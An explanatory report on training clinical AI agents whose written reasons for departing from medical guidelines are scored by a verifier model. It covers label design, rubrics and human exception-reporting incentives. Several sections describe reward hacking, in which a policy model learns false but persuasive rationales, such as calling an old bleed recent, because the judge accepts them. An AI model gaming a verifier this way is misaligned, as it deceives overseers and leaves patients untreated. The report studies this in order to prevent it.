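# Persuasive but wrong justifications for clinical guideline deviation, and the verifier models that accept them

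## Guideline deviations, written reasons and the models that judge them

Medical societies and health authorities publish clinical practice guidelines, which recommend how to diagnose and treat a condition. Doctors follow them for many patients and depart from them for others, and good practice is to write down why. Researchers have begun to train language models, the programs behind chatbots, to make treatment decisions as well, and a model that never departed from a guideline would treat some patients badly. One way to allow departures is to have the model explain them and a second language model judge the explanations. Training then rewards whatever the second model accepts, which can include explanations that are convincing but wrong.

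### Guidelines and the patients they do not fit

In 2011 the US Institute of Medicine defined guidelines as statements containing "recommendations intended to optimize patient care", based on a systematic review of the evidence and a weighing of the benefits and harms of the alternatives. *Implementation of study results in guidelines and adherence to guidelines* (Waldfahrer, 2016) also gives the German definition, which describes guidelines as support for physicians and patients deciding on care in specific circumstances. Neither definition makes guidelines binding. German medicine also has directives, which are binding, and a physician who ignores one may face a penalty. Guidelines provide what Waldfahrer calls "corridors of action" for standard situations, and no law punishes a physician simply for deviating from a guideline.

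A guideline deviation is a clinical action that differs from what the applicable guideline recommends for that patient, so anyone who wants to count deviations first has to settle which guideline applies, and in which version. For a time, two German societies had separate guidelines on sinus inflammation, one for general practitioners and one for ear, nose and throat specialists. Each recommendation carries a grade, from "must" through "should" and "can" to "must not", and even a "must" allows an exception that the physician documents. Grades can also change. An earlier German guideline on sudden hearing loss gave intravenous prednisolone, 250 mg on three successive days, a "must", which was lowered to "should" after a reassessment of the literature.

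*Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) lists the usual reasons a careful doctor might deviate from a guideline: several illnesses at once, the patient's preferences, and local constraints. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, trace the problem to how guidelines are made. People write them for other people to use, which limits how complicated their decision trees can be, and the committees that write them meet too rarely to keep up with new evidence.

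Their example is a published case of an 87-year-old woman with heart failure and swollen legs. The swelling was a side effect of diltiazem, and the furosemide she took for it was making her low potassium worse. Her physician stopped the diltiazem and cut the furosemide. When Kaul and Khurshid put the case to OpenEvidence, a question-answering service for doctors, it returned what it called a guideline-directed plan, which raised the furosemide dose. The plan dealt correctly with the heart failure but missed the chain of side effects, which a heart failure decision tree has no branch for.

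Even so, a doctor's deviation alone is weak evidence of whether the doctor was right. Kaul and Khurshid cite large studies that found only about 55 to 60% agreement with guidelines in practice, and they expect that some of the deviations come from outdated training or ignorance.

A score that counts only compliance does not account for this. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) uses such a score. A judge model records 1 if the guideline's recommendation appears in the tested model's answer and 0 if it does not. This is a reasonable way to test whether a model knows the guideline, but it would do harm as a training signal. Patients with a heart attack should normally receive aspirin on admission, and a model trained on this score would earn a point for giving aspirin to a patient who is allergic to it.

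### Three ways to count an exception

People who measure hospital quality faced this problem long before language models. Higashi (2010), in *Lessons learned in the development of process quality indicators for cancer care*, describes a Japanese project that produced 206 quality indicators. Each indicator specifies a group of patients and the care they should receive, and a hospital's score is the share of that group that received it. "No rule is free of exceptions", Higashi writes, giving aspirin allergy as the example and describing three ways to handle exceptions.

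Suppose a hospital has ten patients who are eligible for the recommended care. Seven receive it, two miss it for no good reason, and one doesn't receive it because it would harm them. If the measure doesn't allow for exceptions, the hospital scores 7 out of 10.

The hospital could take the exceptional patient out of the count, which gives 7 out of 9, or 0.78. It could instead count that patient as having received the care, provided the doctor documented the reason, which gives 8 out of 10, or 0.80. Higashi objects to exclusion because it gives the doctor no credit for recognising the exception, which is part of good care. The drawback of crediting the exception is that the group then mixes patients who had the treatment with patients who did not, which blurs any link between the score and patient outcomes.

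The remaining option is to lower the target instead of judging individual cases. If about 5% of patients are likely to be exceptions, the hospital aims for 95%. Reviewers then do not have to make judgements that thin records often cannot support, and nobody gains by relabelling missed care as an exception. But the true share of exceptions differs between populations, so comparisons between them become unreliable.

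The Japanese project mostly counted documented exceptions as adherence. Its indicator for stage 3 colorectal cancer, for example, counts patients who had standard chemotherapy within eight weeks of surgery "or who have reasons for not receiving chemotherapy".

Someone training an AI system will probably also end up giving credit for documented reasons. If they excluded the exceptions, the model couldn't learn from the cases that call for judgement. Lowering the target wouldn't work either, because a target describes a whole population and training needs a score for each answer. If they do give credit for documented reasons, they have to decide who checks them.

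Waldfahrer strongly recommends that German physicians clearly explain in writing any deviation from a valid guideline, especially if the guideline rests on more than informal expert agreement. In a dispute, the note helps to show that the physician knew the guideline and had reasons for deviating from it in that case. Even with such a note, courts still have to examine the individual case with the help of medical experts.

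Higashi raises a related concern that indicators based on records may measure the quality of documentation more than the quality of care. The paper argues that documentation is part of care because miscommunication is a major cause of medical errors. This argument is reasonable for a hospital team but weaker for a language model, which can write a polished note about a bad decision as easily as about a good one.

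### From case to update

The policy model is the language model being trained. It chooses the clinical action and writes the deviation rationale, a free-text explanation for deviating from a guideline. The verifier is a second language model that judges the rationale.

1. The policy model receives a case: a patient's history, results and current medicines, or a summary of them.
2. It chooses an action, such as prescribing a drug or withholding it.
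3. If the action deviates from the guideline, it writes a rationale.
4. The verifier returns a verdict on the rationale, for instance "justified" or "not justified".
5. A program turns the verdict into a number, the reward. In the simplest scheme an accepted rationale earns 1 and a rejected one 0.
6. The training algorithm adjusts the policy model in the light of that number.

The last step is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts the same case several times without being shown a correct answer. Each attempt gets a score, and the algorithm changes the model's internal settings to make higher-scoring attempts more likely. Chen, Franco Valiente and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning In Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning*, use a common version that compares each attempt with the others for the same patient. Their algorithm applies the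 result to every word fragment in the attempt. In a pipeline for deviations built this way, a favourable verdict on the rationale would also make the model more likely to repeat the decision that the rationale defends.

Reinforcement learning has worked best where a program can check the answer. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model by rewarding final answers that matched known correct ones. Its score on a mathematics competition for school students rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. They list a reliable verifier among the method's requirements.

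Treatment decisions rarely have a known correct answer. Chen and colleagues point out that several plans may be defensible for one patient, and that the plan in the record is only the one a particular doctor chose. This pushes designers towards reference-free judging, in which the verifier assesses an answer or a rationale without access to a known correct answer. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, argues that such a judge can only assess whether an answer looks correct. A verifier may have the whole patient record and still be reference-free, because the record does not show which decision was right.

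### Two invented patients

Patients A and B are invented 78-year-olds with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that allows clots to form in the heart and travel to the brain. *Practical Recommendations for Anticoagulation in Patients With Atrial Fibrillation* (Johner and Gencer, 2026) puts the lifetime risk of stroke without anticoagulants, drugs that hinder clotting, at about one in three. In older placebo-controlled trials, one class of these drugs cut the risk of stroke by 64%. European guidelines estimate a patient's risk with a points score, and age alone adds two points from 75 onward, according to *Spotlight on the 2024 ESC/EACTS management of atrial fibrillation guidelines*. Two points generally mean a yearly stroke risk of at least 2%, so the guideline recommends an anticoagulant for both patients.

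The agent withholds treatment from both patients. Its rationale for patient A is: "This patient has had a recent major bleed. The danger of further haemorrhage currently outweighs the expected protection against stroke." For patient B, it is: "In view of a recent major bleed, the danger of further haemorrhage outweighs the protection against stroke that treatment would offer."

Patient A bled ten days ago. Haemoglobin, the oxygen-carrying protein whose level drops with blood loss, fell by 5.2 g/dL, from 12.8 to 7.6. A widely used international definition, quoted in *Major Bleeding in the Emergency Department*, counts a bleed as major if haemoglobin falls by 2 g/dL or more. Patient B bled six years ago and has a stable haemoglobin of 13.1 g/dL.

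A's deviation is defensible. Johner and Gencer list recent major bleeding as a possible contraindication, depending on where the bleed was, how severe it was, how long ago it stopped and whether doctors have treated its cause. The decision is still open to argument, because they also hold that most patients benefit from restarting anticoagulants after a major bleed, and they call the timing an area of significant uncertainty. B's stated reason is false, because six years is not recent. *Managing bleeds on anticoagulant therapy* (2026) also advises against prolonged interruption once the bleeding is under control and its source treated, because patients left without anticoagulants have more heart attacks and strokes and die more often.

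A verifier that receives only the rationale cannot tell the two patients apart. If it accepts both rationales, the agent earns a reward for leaving B unprotected, and if it rejects both, the agent loses reward for a cautious decision about A. More medical knowledge would not help, because whether the deviation is justified depends on the date of the bleed, which neither rationale contains.

Training can teach the policy model to exploit this blind spot. Suppose the model makes several attempts at B's case, and two of them withhold the drug. One gives the true reason, a bleed six years ago, and the verifier rejects it as too old to matter. The other calls the same bleed recent, and the verifier accepts it. The training update then makes the false justification more likely and the true one less likely, even if the model has no intention to deceive. This is reward hacking, in which the measured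 reward goes up without an improvement in what it was meant to measure.

### What researchers have and have not tested

No published experiment appears to have trained a clinical agent on deviation rationales judged by a model. The closest work is by Chen and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, who built a training environment from the records of 950 people with colon cancer. The agent starts from a one-line summary, asks for further information and then recommends a first treatment. A fixed judge model gives separate scores from 0 to 5 for the information gathering, the treatment and the reasoning. Chen and colleagues rewarded agreement with what oncologists had documented, rather than agreement with guidelines, because practice often deviates from guidelines.

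Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, improved from 1.88 to 3.45 on treatment and from 1.93 to 2.79 on reasoning under the better of the two training methods. But the judge is given the treating clinician's plan and reasons as a reference, which the agent never receives. A verifier of deviation rationales would usually have no such reference.

In a secondary comparison, four oncologists worked through 34 of the test cases in the same environment. The judge gave their reasoning an average score of 2.68, compared with 2.80 for the trained model and 3.00 for GPT-5.2, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, on the same cases. The models may have reasoned better, or the judge may also give credit for spelling an argument out at length, which busy doctors tend not to do. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations because the same judge supplied both the training reward and the final scores.

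Other clinical papers address related problems. *Guideline-Based Medical Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) teaches models the rules of three intensive-care scores along with synthetic or hand-picked exceptions, but the models do not have to argue for an exception. In *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning* (2026), one model generates plausible guideline-style chains of decisions, which help determine the reward for the model being trained. This training targets reasoning that resembles a guideline, which is nearly the opposite of a justified deviation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) reports that a policy can raise its average score by asking fewer questions or choosing a broadly aggressive action, without learning the clinical process behind the score. This kind of failure therefore occurs in clinical training, though nobody has yet shown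 it with written reasons for deviating from a guideline.

The rest of the evidence comes from related research. Some experiments hold the judge fixed and change what it reads. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, a 2026 study of 14 judge models, found that adding a plausible explanation to a wrong answer made the judges about 13 percentage points less likely to reject it, on average. Other experiments train a model against a judge and measure how far the judge's acceptance rate diverges from the model's accuracy. In Zhou's main experiment, on grade-school mathematics, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94% while the share that were correct stayed near 20%. Zhou had suppressed the model's reasoning to keep its accuracy low, so the size of that gap doesn't predict the gap for a capable clinical system. A separate medical literature examines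 the reasons clinicians write when they override a recommendation.

The experiments on judges are a better guide to how a judge of clinical deviations might be fooled than to how often it would be. A mathematics problem has one right answer, so researchers can count exactly how often a judge was fooled, but competent doctors could disagree about whether the agent was wrong at all in patient A's case.

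## Deciding what counts as a justified deviation

Before anyone can train or test a verifier, clinicians have to label a set of deviations to compare its verdicts with. The label "justified" covers three separate questions, and a rationale can do well on one and badly on another.

### Three tests

Raters have to judge whether the facts in the rationale are true. They also have to judge the warrant, which is the step from those facts to the conclusion, by asking whether the facts would be a good enough reason to deviate if they were true and were the only relevant facts. Finally, they have to judge whether the action was right for the patient, given everything the doctors could have known at the time.

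The table applies these tests to patients A and B from the previous section, and to two variants of them. In every case the agent withholds the anticoagulant.

| Patient and stated reason | Are the facts true? | Would they warrant deviating? | Was withholding right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, who bled ten days ago: "recent major bleed" | Yes | Yes | Arguable |
| B, who bled six years ago: "recent major bleed" | No | Yes | No |
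| B: "major bleed six years ago" | Yes | No | No |
| B, who also refused anticoagulants last month after a full discussion: "recent major bleed" | No | Yes | Yes |
| A, whose source of bleeding doctors have treated and whose specialist advises restarting: "recent major bleed" | Yes | Yes | No |

Four of the five rows give the same reason. A verifier without the record can assess only the warrant, but with the record it could also catch the false "recent" in B's rationale. The last row is harder because the stated reason is true and the flaw is what the rationale leaves out.

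The designer has to decide how to label the row with the refusal. Withholding the drug was right, because a patient who understands the risks may decline treatment, but the stated reason was false. If raters label this case "justified", training will reward a false statement because it accompanied a good decision, and the policy model may then use the same statement to defend bad ones. It is safer to call a deviation justified only if it passes all three tests, and to store the three answers separately so the designer can see whether a verifier goes wrong on the facts, the medical reasoning or missing context.

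The patient's outcome is a poor substitute for judging the action itself. At a yearly stroke risk of 2%, about 98 of 100 untreated patients like B would have no stroke in the first year. A label based on outcomes would mark the decision not to treat as right for all 98.

### Reasons and the traces they leave

A rater can check the facts more easily for some kinds of reason than for others. The Quality and Outcomes Framework, a UK scheme that began in 2004 and pays general practices partly for the quality of their care, provides a ready-made list of reasons. It lets practices leave a patient out of a quality calculation on any of nine grounds, which is called exception reporting. *Doctor behaviour under a pay for performance contract* (Gravelle, Sutton and Ma, 2008) reproduces the full list, which includes contraindications, intolerance, refusal and unavailable services. The list omits failed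 alternatives, probably because the scheme's indicators mostly call for a test or treatment, whereas clinicians usually cite failed alternatives to justify a treatment that the guideline advises against.

Contraindications are the easiest to check because an allergy, a diagnosis or a laboratory result is normally recorded as a retrievable entry with a value, a date and an author. Patient A's fall in haemoglobin is an example.

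Intolerance is clearly documented only if the patient reported the side effect and someone wrote it down. A prescription that stops after two weeks may mean that the patient couldn't tolerate the medicine or just forgot to renew it. Failed alternatives can also be hard to confirm. Earlier prescriptions are usually on record, but their failure may appear only in a free-text note, and medicines that the patient bought without a prescription may not appear at all.

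A refusal happens in conversation, so the evidence for it is usually what the clinician wrote afterwards. The UK scheme requires a note in the medical record when a patient declines a test or treatment. Whether a service is unavailable depends on the local health system, so a rater would do better to check the clinic's own information than the patient's chart.

Coded reasons are less informative than they look. *Associations between exemption and survival outcomes* (Kontopantelis, Springate and colleagues, 2015) explains that practice computer systems have fewer codes than there are permitted reasons, so some codes cover several reasons. When a practice exempts a patient from every indicator for a disease, the specific reason may not be recorded.

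### What clinicians write

Brown, Zelch and colleagues (2022), in *A Qualitative Description of Clinician Free-Text Rationales Entered within Accountable Justification Interventions*, collected the reasons primary care clinicians in Chicago typed when they went ahead with an order despite an alert. The alerts concerned opioids, risky prescribing for older people, and tests that guidelines discourage in older people. Clinicians who kept the order saw a text box. If they left it empty, a note that they had given no justification went into a report colleagues could read.

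The clinicians wrote a justification in 64% of these encounters, for a total of 560. The justifications averaged 28.7 characters, about the length of one entry, "pain not responsive to nsaids" (common anti-inflammatory painkillers). Three physicians then scored each justification for clinical appropriateness from the text alone. They discussed 70% of the justifications to agree on a category. Of all the justifications, they still left 65% as uncertain, and judged about 29% appropriate and 6% inappropriate.

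The raters were uncertain about 252 of the 331 justifications for opioids, but only 2 of the 38 for tests. A symptom can be enough to decide whether a urine test is reasonable. For example, the raters accepted "suprapubic tenderness and urgency" but rejected "cloudy urine with odor". Whether an opioid prescription is reasonable depends more on what the patient has already tried and what else is wrong, and 29 characters are rarely enough to explain that.

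When the raters did reach a verdict, they had to assume the stated facts were true. They accepted "have exhausted alternatives", which names no alternatives. They also accepted a note that the benefits outweighed the risks and that the patient understood the risks, though it didn't specify any benefits or risks. A policy model could write either justification about any patient, and a verifier trained on labels like these would learn to accept them.

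Kjelle, Brandsæter and colleagues (2025), in *Quality of referrals and adherence to guidelines for adult patients*, found similar problems in Norway. Six radiologists read the same 283 requests for head scans after minimal to moderate injuries. They could rate each request as justified within the guideline, justified outside it or not justified, or ask for more information. They saw the text of the request and the patient's age and sex, but not the medical record.

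On average, the six raters called 17% of the requests justified outside the guideline, with individual figures from 13% to 23%. They disagreed on 168 requests (59%), even if "justified within the guideline" and "justified outside the guideline" count as the same answer. All six called another 115 requests justified, but they placed 81 of those within the guideline, so all six could have agreed on at most 34 justified deviations.

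The radiologists directly contradicted each other less often than these figures suggest. In 109 of the 168 disputed cases, some called the request justified and the rest wanted more information. Only 21 cases split purely between "justified" and "not justified". The radiologists also handled missing information differently. One asked for more information on 31% of requests and another on 1.5%, and many wrote down assumptions instead. One radiologist chose "outside guideline", noting in a comment that this assumed the injury was more than 24 hours old.

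### What reviewers find in the chart

Reviewers who work from patients' records accept far more deviations. Global Family Doctor's *Medical exceptions to quality measures are usually justified* (2010) summarises a study by Stephen Persell and colleagues at Northwestern University. Physicians could record a medical exception to any of 16 quality measures, and over seven months they recorded 650. Of these, 36 had no medical reason. A panel of peers judged 93.6% of the other 614 appropriate, 3.1% inappropriate and 3.3% uncertain.

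That average is high largely because of preventive services such as screening, which supplied more than half of the exceptions. The panel found only two of these inappropriate, according to Cardiovascular Business' *AIM*. For heart disease, heart failure and diabetes together, the appropriate share works out at about 87%. In 78 of the 650 cases, the physician had recorded that the patient did not have the diagnosis that triggered the alert. If the physician was right, the guideline never applied, so the case isn't a deviation.

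Researchers at five other American practices checked software that searched electronic records for reasons not to give recommended heart drugs. Reviewers who read the records by hand confirmed 92.6% of the exceptions the software reported, but the software was much less reliable when it reported a failure of care. In 74.6% of the reported failures they sampled, the reviewers found either a prescription for the drug or a valid exception that the software had missed. It would therefore be a mistake to label a deviation unjustified just because a search finds no reason for it. Clinicians at these practices also prescribed the recommended drug to many patients who had a valid exception, so a contraindication on file does not prove that deviating was the better choice.

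*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) shows the sharpest contrast between the reasons doctors recorded and the decisions they made. Doctors at two Saudi hospitals overrode 95% of 4.4 million medication alerts. Only 0.3% of the override reasons were free text, and 68% of those entries were meaningless, such as "Gjgfh". Yet when two clinical pharmacists checked the patients' health records for a sample of 307 overrides, they judged 79.5% appropriate.

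The pharmacists drew their sample from all overrides, with or without free text, and took similar numbers from most types of alert, so the 79.5% is not an estimate for the hospitals as a whole. The share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 43% for alerts about new drug allergies to 100% for alerts about switching a drug from injection to an oral form. Still, the study gives reason not to use the quality of a clinician's note as a label for the quality of the decision.

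Access to the chart probably explains much of the gap between these studies and the ones that used text alone. Brown and colleagues say they are not surprised that so many ratings were uncertain, since the raters did not see the rest of the encounter report. But no group rated the same cases both with and without the chart, and the studies differed in other ways. Physicians in the 2010 study chose when to record an exception, so those with a weak reason may have recorded nothing. In Brown's clinics, the text box opened whenever a clinician refused to cancel an order. In the Saudi hospitals, the system prompted doctors for a reason millions of times, which probably encouraged them to get past the prompt with as little effort as possible.

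### When writing a reason changes the decision

Requiring clinicians to write a reason can also change which deviations happen. The text boxes in Brown's study follow a design that researchers first tried on antibiotic prescriptions for coughs, colds and similar infections, most of which are viral. The idea was that clinicians would not want colleagues to read a poor justification.

*Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* (Persell, Doctor and colleagues, 2016) tested the text box in a pilot trial with 28 clinicians and found no significant effect. The odds ratio was 0.98, where 1 means no difference, but the confidence interval ran from 0.42 to 2.29, so the trial could have missed a large effect in either direction. Inappropriate prescribing also fell from 24.7% to 5.2% of visits across the whole trial, which left little room for the text box to make a difference.

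A larger follow-up trial used the same methods and did find an effect. The systematic review *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change* puts the reduction in inappropriate prescribing at 7.0 percentage points.

The deviations available for labelling from a clinic with such a rule are a selected group, because clinicians have already dropped some orders they would not have wanted to defend. We should not expect the same benefit from a language model, because the rule relies on clinicians' concern for their reputation and the policy model's only incentive is the reward.

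### When an exception pays

The 2010 study had no financial incentives and warned that its findings could differ if there were any. Reward gives a policy model in training a similar incentive. The closest human comparison is the UK scheme, which in its early years determined about a quarter of general practitioners' income.

For each indicator, a practice's score was N / (P − E), where N is the number of patients who met the target, P is the number with the disease, and E is the number whom the practice reported as exceptions. This is the method of excluding exceptions that Higashi objected to, but here the score also affected the practice's pay. The practice could raise its score by treating more patients, which increases N, or by reporting more exceptions, which reduces the denominator.

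One indicator measured the percentage of patients with coronary heart disease whose blood pressure was no higher than 150/90. Payment rose linearly from zero at a score of 25% to the full 19 points at 70%. A practice with 100 heart patients, 63 of whom met the target, would score 63% and earn about 16 points. If it reported ten of the other 37 as exceptions, its score would rise to 63/90, or 70%, and it would earn all 19 points without treating anyone else. In 2005/06 the extra points were worth roughly £370 to a practice of average size with an average share of heart patients.

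Some exceptions were easier to stretch than others. Lowrie, McConnachie and colleagues (2017), in *Incentivised chronic disease management and the inverse equity hypothesis*, set out the four categories that Scottish practices used:

- **Registration and diagnosis date** covered patients who had only just joined the practice or received the diagnosis. An auditor can check the dates.
- **Other** covered unavailable services.
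- **Unsuitable** ranged from allergies, which an auditor can look up, to "extreme frailty", which is a matter of judgement.
- **Informed dissent** covered patients who declined a test or treatment, and also patients who did not come for a review after at least three invitations in a year.

The categories were also unstable. In England, a patient who ignored three invitations counted as "unsuitable". The Scottish reporting system kept only the first reason on a patient's record, even if the practice had entered several.

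The best evidence of gaming comes from Gravelle and colleagues, who studied 916 Scottish practices. A practice gained from reporting another exception only if it was below the upper threshold for an indicator. The average price of a point also rose from £70 in the first year to £124.60 in the second. Gravelle and colleagues therefore looked at whether practices that were below a threshold in the first year reported more exceptions in the second, after allowing for differences in patients' age, illness and deprivation.

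Practices reported more exceptions on indicators where they had previously fallen short, at 8.55% of patients compared with an estimated 7.25% without the incentive. The difference is about 15% of the exceptions in those cases, although the paper's abstract gives a lower estimate of 10.9%. The pattern appeared in 60 of the 65 indicators and was statistically significant in 36. It also held in comparisons of indicators within the same practice, which makes it harder to attribute to some practices having more difficult patients.

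Evidence also suggests that most doctors did not exploit the scheme. Gravelle and colleagues calculated that practices above the thresholds could have treated 11.8% fewer patients without losing income. Contemporary Pediatrics' *exception reporting improves pay performance benefits* reports that Tim Doran and colleagues analysed 8,105 practices in England and concluded that gaming was rare. The antibiotic pilot did not tie payments to results, but it gave clinicians a reason to disguise their prescribing. Persell and colleagues found no sign that clinicians switched to diagnoses that would excuse an antibiotic.

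Other findings fit either reading. Kontopantelis and colleagues found that patients with an exception for a contraindication had a 37% higher risk of death in the following year than those without an exception, after adjusting for age, illness and other differences. One would expect this if doctors were exempting frail people for good reasons, but missed care could also contribute. In diabetes, 48% of exempted patients met the quality standards anyway. Some may have changed their minds after refusing, and others may never have needed an exception. Lowrie and colleagues found that practices in the most deprived areas had about twice the odds of reporting informed dissent, which could be because patients are hard to reach or because practices give up too soon.

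Totals cannot show which exceptions were false. Gravelle and colleagues had only counts for each practice, so part of the increase they found may consist of genuine exceptions that practices hadn't recorded until they had a financial reason to. *Opting out of the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF)* reports that practices that left the scheme tended to have lower exception rates, but its data also could not show whether the exceptions were clinically justified.

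The money probably produced a modest number of unwarranted exceptions. That is only mildly reassuring for someone training a policy model. Gravelle and colleagues assume that gaming has a downside for doctors, such as discomfort at breaching professional ethics or the risk of a penalty. A policy model faces no such downside unless the designer puts one into the reward.

### Building the labels

Raters should see the patient's chart as it stood when the agent made its decision. Without it, they can judge the warrant but cannot check the facts or notice what the rationale leaves out. They should not see later entries, because a rater who knows that the patient later had a stroke will find it hard to judge the decision fairly.

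Each case needs several raters who work independently before they discuss it, because even experienced specialists differ. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, Kjelle and colleagues found agreement of 0.70 among the three consultants and 0.43 among the three trainees. The Saudi pharmacists settled every disagreement by discussion, which gives one label per case but hides which cases were contentious, so the original ratings are worth keeping too. The work is expensive but feasible. Peer review in the 2010 study took less than five minutes per case, and at five minutes, three raters would need 250 hours in total for 1,000 deviations.

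The set also needs enough unjustified deviations. In the 2010 study, the panel found only 19 inappropriate exceptions among 614. A verifier that accepted every exception would have agreed with the panel about 94% of the time, but its false-positive rate (the share of unjustified deviations it accepts) would have been 100%. Clinicians' records contain so few unjustified deviations that the designer will have to create some, for instance by changing the date of the bleed in a justified case.

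Finally, raters must be able to answer "uncertain". If the form forces a yes or no, unsure raters will guess, and the verifier will learn to reproduce their guesses. The Norwegian radiologists had this option and used it at very different rates, so the instructions should define when it applies. Recording why a rater was uncertain also helps. If the chart lacks a fact, someone may be able to find it, but more facts would not necessarily settle a case like patient A's.

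## Putting the verifier into the reward

Once clinicians have labelled a set of deviations, the designer can use a verifier in training. This means deciding what input the verifier gets, what it returns, and how a program turns its output into reward.

### What the verifier sees

A verifier given only the rationale takes little compute to run but can judge only the warrant. Giving it the record as well lets it check the facts, but this is still hard because the rationale draws attention to some facts and away from others, and records are long. *CLR-voyance* (Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues, 2026) allowed 65,536 tokens of context for its model to read a single hospital admission. In the version of patient A's case where the specialist advises restarting the drug, the verifier would have to find an entry that the rationale never mentions.

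The designer could instead hide the rationale and show the verifier only the record and the proposed action, so that persuasive wording has no effect on the verdict. But the verifier would miss anything that appears only in the rationale, such as a refusal the patient has just voiced. The agent would also have no incentive to write a true rationale, because nothing would score it.

Judges are more useful in training when they have information that the policy model lacks. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on a judge's ratings from 1 to 10 and tested it on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. The model scored 23.9% when the judge rated its training answers unaided, and 31.7% when the judge could compare them with a reference answer. For guideline deviations, clinicians' labels could serve as the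 reference in the cases they cover, but testing would then require other labelled cases.

### One score or a list of criteria

The simplest verifier returns a single verdict or rating. Gunjal and colleagues tested a more detailed approach where a language model first writes a rubric, or list of criteria, for each question. For a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man with severely acidic blood, the criteria include using the right formula, recommending about 150 mEq over the first four hours, and explaining why a full correction would be risky.

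Each criterion has a weight: 1.0 if it is essential, 0.7 if important, 0.3 if optional, and 0.9 if it concerns avoiding a common error. A judge model marks each criterion as met (1) or not met (0), and a program calculates the reward:

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here w is the weight of a criterion, c is the judge's mark, and k is the number of criteria. Dividing by the total weight keeps rewards comparable between questions with long and short rubrics.

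The alternative is to show the judge the whole rubric and ask for one overall rating from 1 to 10, which the program rescales to 0 to 1. This method did best overall in the experiments. Gunjal and colleagues found fixed weights brittle and hard to tune, although a weighted sum is easier to interpret. Compared with ratings given without a rubric or reference, the overall rating improved HealthBench scores by up to 31% in relative terms, and scores on a multiple-choice science test by 7%. As in the colon cancer experiment, one judge model supplied both the training rewards and the HealthBench scores, which may inflate the larger gain. The smaller gain is more convincing because the multiple-choice test has an answer key.

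A weighted sum also allows a deviation rationale's high scores on everything else to make up for a false fact. The table shows scores for three rationales on an invented rubric.

| Criterion | Weight | A: "recent major bleed" | B: "recent major bleed" | B: "major bleed six years ago" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The timing matches the record | 1.0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The stated facts would warrant withholding | 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
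| It weighs bleeding against stroke | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It is clearly written | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Reward** | | **1.00** | **0.67** | **0.67** |

The agent earns two thirds of the full reward for leaving B unprotected, whether or not it tells the truth about the bleed. A judge giving an overall rating could treat the false date as disqualifying, but readers could not tell from the rating alone whether it had. A simple fix is to give no reward if the agent fails either of the first two criteria. This rule would be more precise if the verifier judged each claim in the rationale separately.

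The criteria need to fit the case, since a fixed list of general ones, such as whether the response contains correct information, did worse than rubrics for individual questions. Language models may also be poor at predicting which errors to guard against. Removing the criteria about common errors left the HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2%, and Gunjal and colleagues suggest that writing good criteria of this kind takes human intuition and expertise. Clinicians would probably have to supply the criteria for errors that matter in deviations, such as describing an old event as recent.

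Some designers subtract penalties for known tricks. Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, trained models on multiple-choice medical questions with known answers. Models had learned to state the answer without reasoning, or to put their reasoning outside the required section, so the reward deducted points for too much text before that section and for reasoning that resembled stock phrases such as "the correct answer is". A similar rule could penalise a rationale that mentions a bleed without a date, but it would not detect a wrong date.

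### How recent medical systems reward reasoning

*Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Reasoning* (Tziakouri and Menolascina, 2025) compared a judge with a simpler calculation. The training and test data came from about 1,800 ratings in American College of Radiology guidelines, which rate whether a scan is appropriate in a given situation and explain why. The policy model had to give both a rating and its reasoning.

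In one version, a small language model compared the reasoning with the experts' explanation and returned a score between 0 and 1. This score was separate from the rewards for correct rating and format, so a response with the wrong rating could still earn credit for its reasoning. In another version, a program replaced the language model. It matched each sentence of the experts' explanation with the most similar sentence in the reasoning and averaged the similarities. The score was this average if the rating was correct and 0 if it was wrong.

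The two versions performed about equally well. On an accuracy measure that weights each rating category equally, the judge version scored 52.7% and the similarity version 51.6%, compared with 45.6% for a model that had the same medical evidence but no reward for reasoning. The judge version took about 40% longer to train than the similarity version. Tziakouri and Menolascina warn that both methods may overlook logical errors. For example, "The bleed was recent" and "the bleed was not recent" would probably count as similar sentences.

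Shen, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MedGuideX*, calculated the reward without a judge model. They used language models to turn 841 American guideline documents into 2,793 short programs, each of which takes a patient's details and returns the recommended action. In reinforcement learning, an answer in the required format earned 1 if it matched the program's output and 0 if it did not. Language models still influence the reward, because they extracted the recommendations and checked the decision trees behind the programs. If they misread a guideline, training will reward the wrong answer every time.

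The programs also made it possible to generate counterfactual questions about how the recommendation would change if one detail about the patient were different. For example, a question could move patient B's bleed from six years ago to ten days ago, which is the distinction an agent needs to learn. The final model trained on counterfactual questions only in an earlier stage, when it learned from worked examples. Reinforcement learning then used ordinary questions, because this combination did best in comparisons.

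Average accuracy on four medical benchmarks rose from 53.3% to 58.8%. Another version, which a judge rewarded for consistency with guideline passages, reached 56.2%. The two versions also differed in other ways, so the gap does not show how much the judge lowered accuracy. A comparison by two physicians is more useful for understanding deviation rationales. They compared the model's explanations with those of GPT-5 on 30 cases that both models had answered correctly. Excluding ties, they preferred the smaller model's explanations in 77% of judgements, although its reinforcement learning had never scored the content of its explanations. It had presumably learned to explain itself well from the worked examples.

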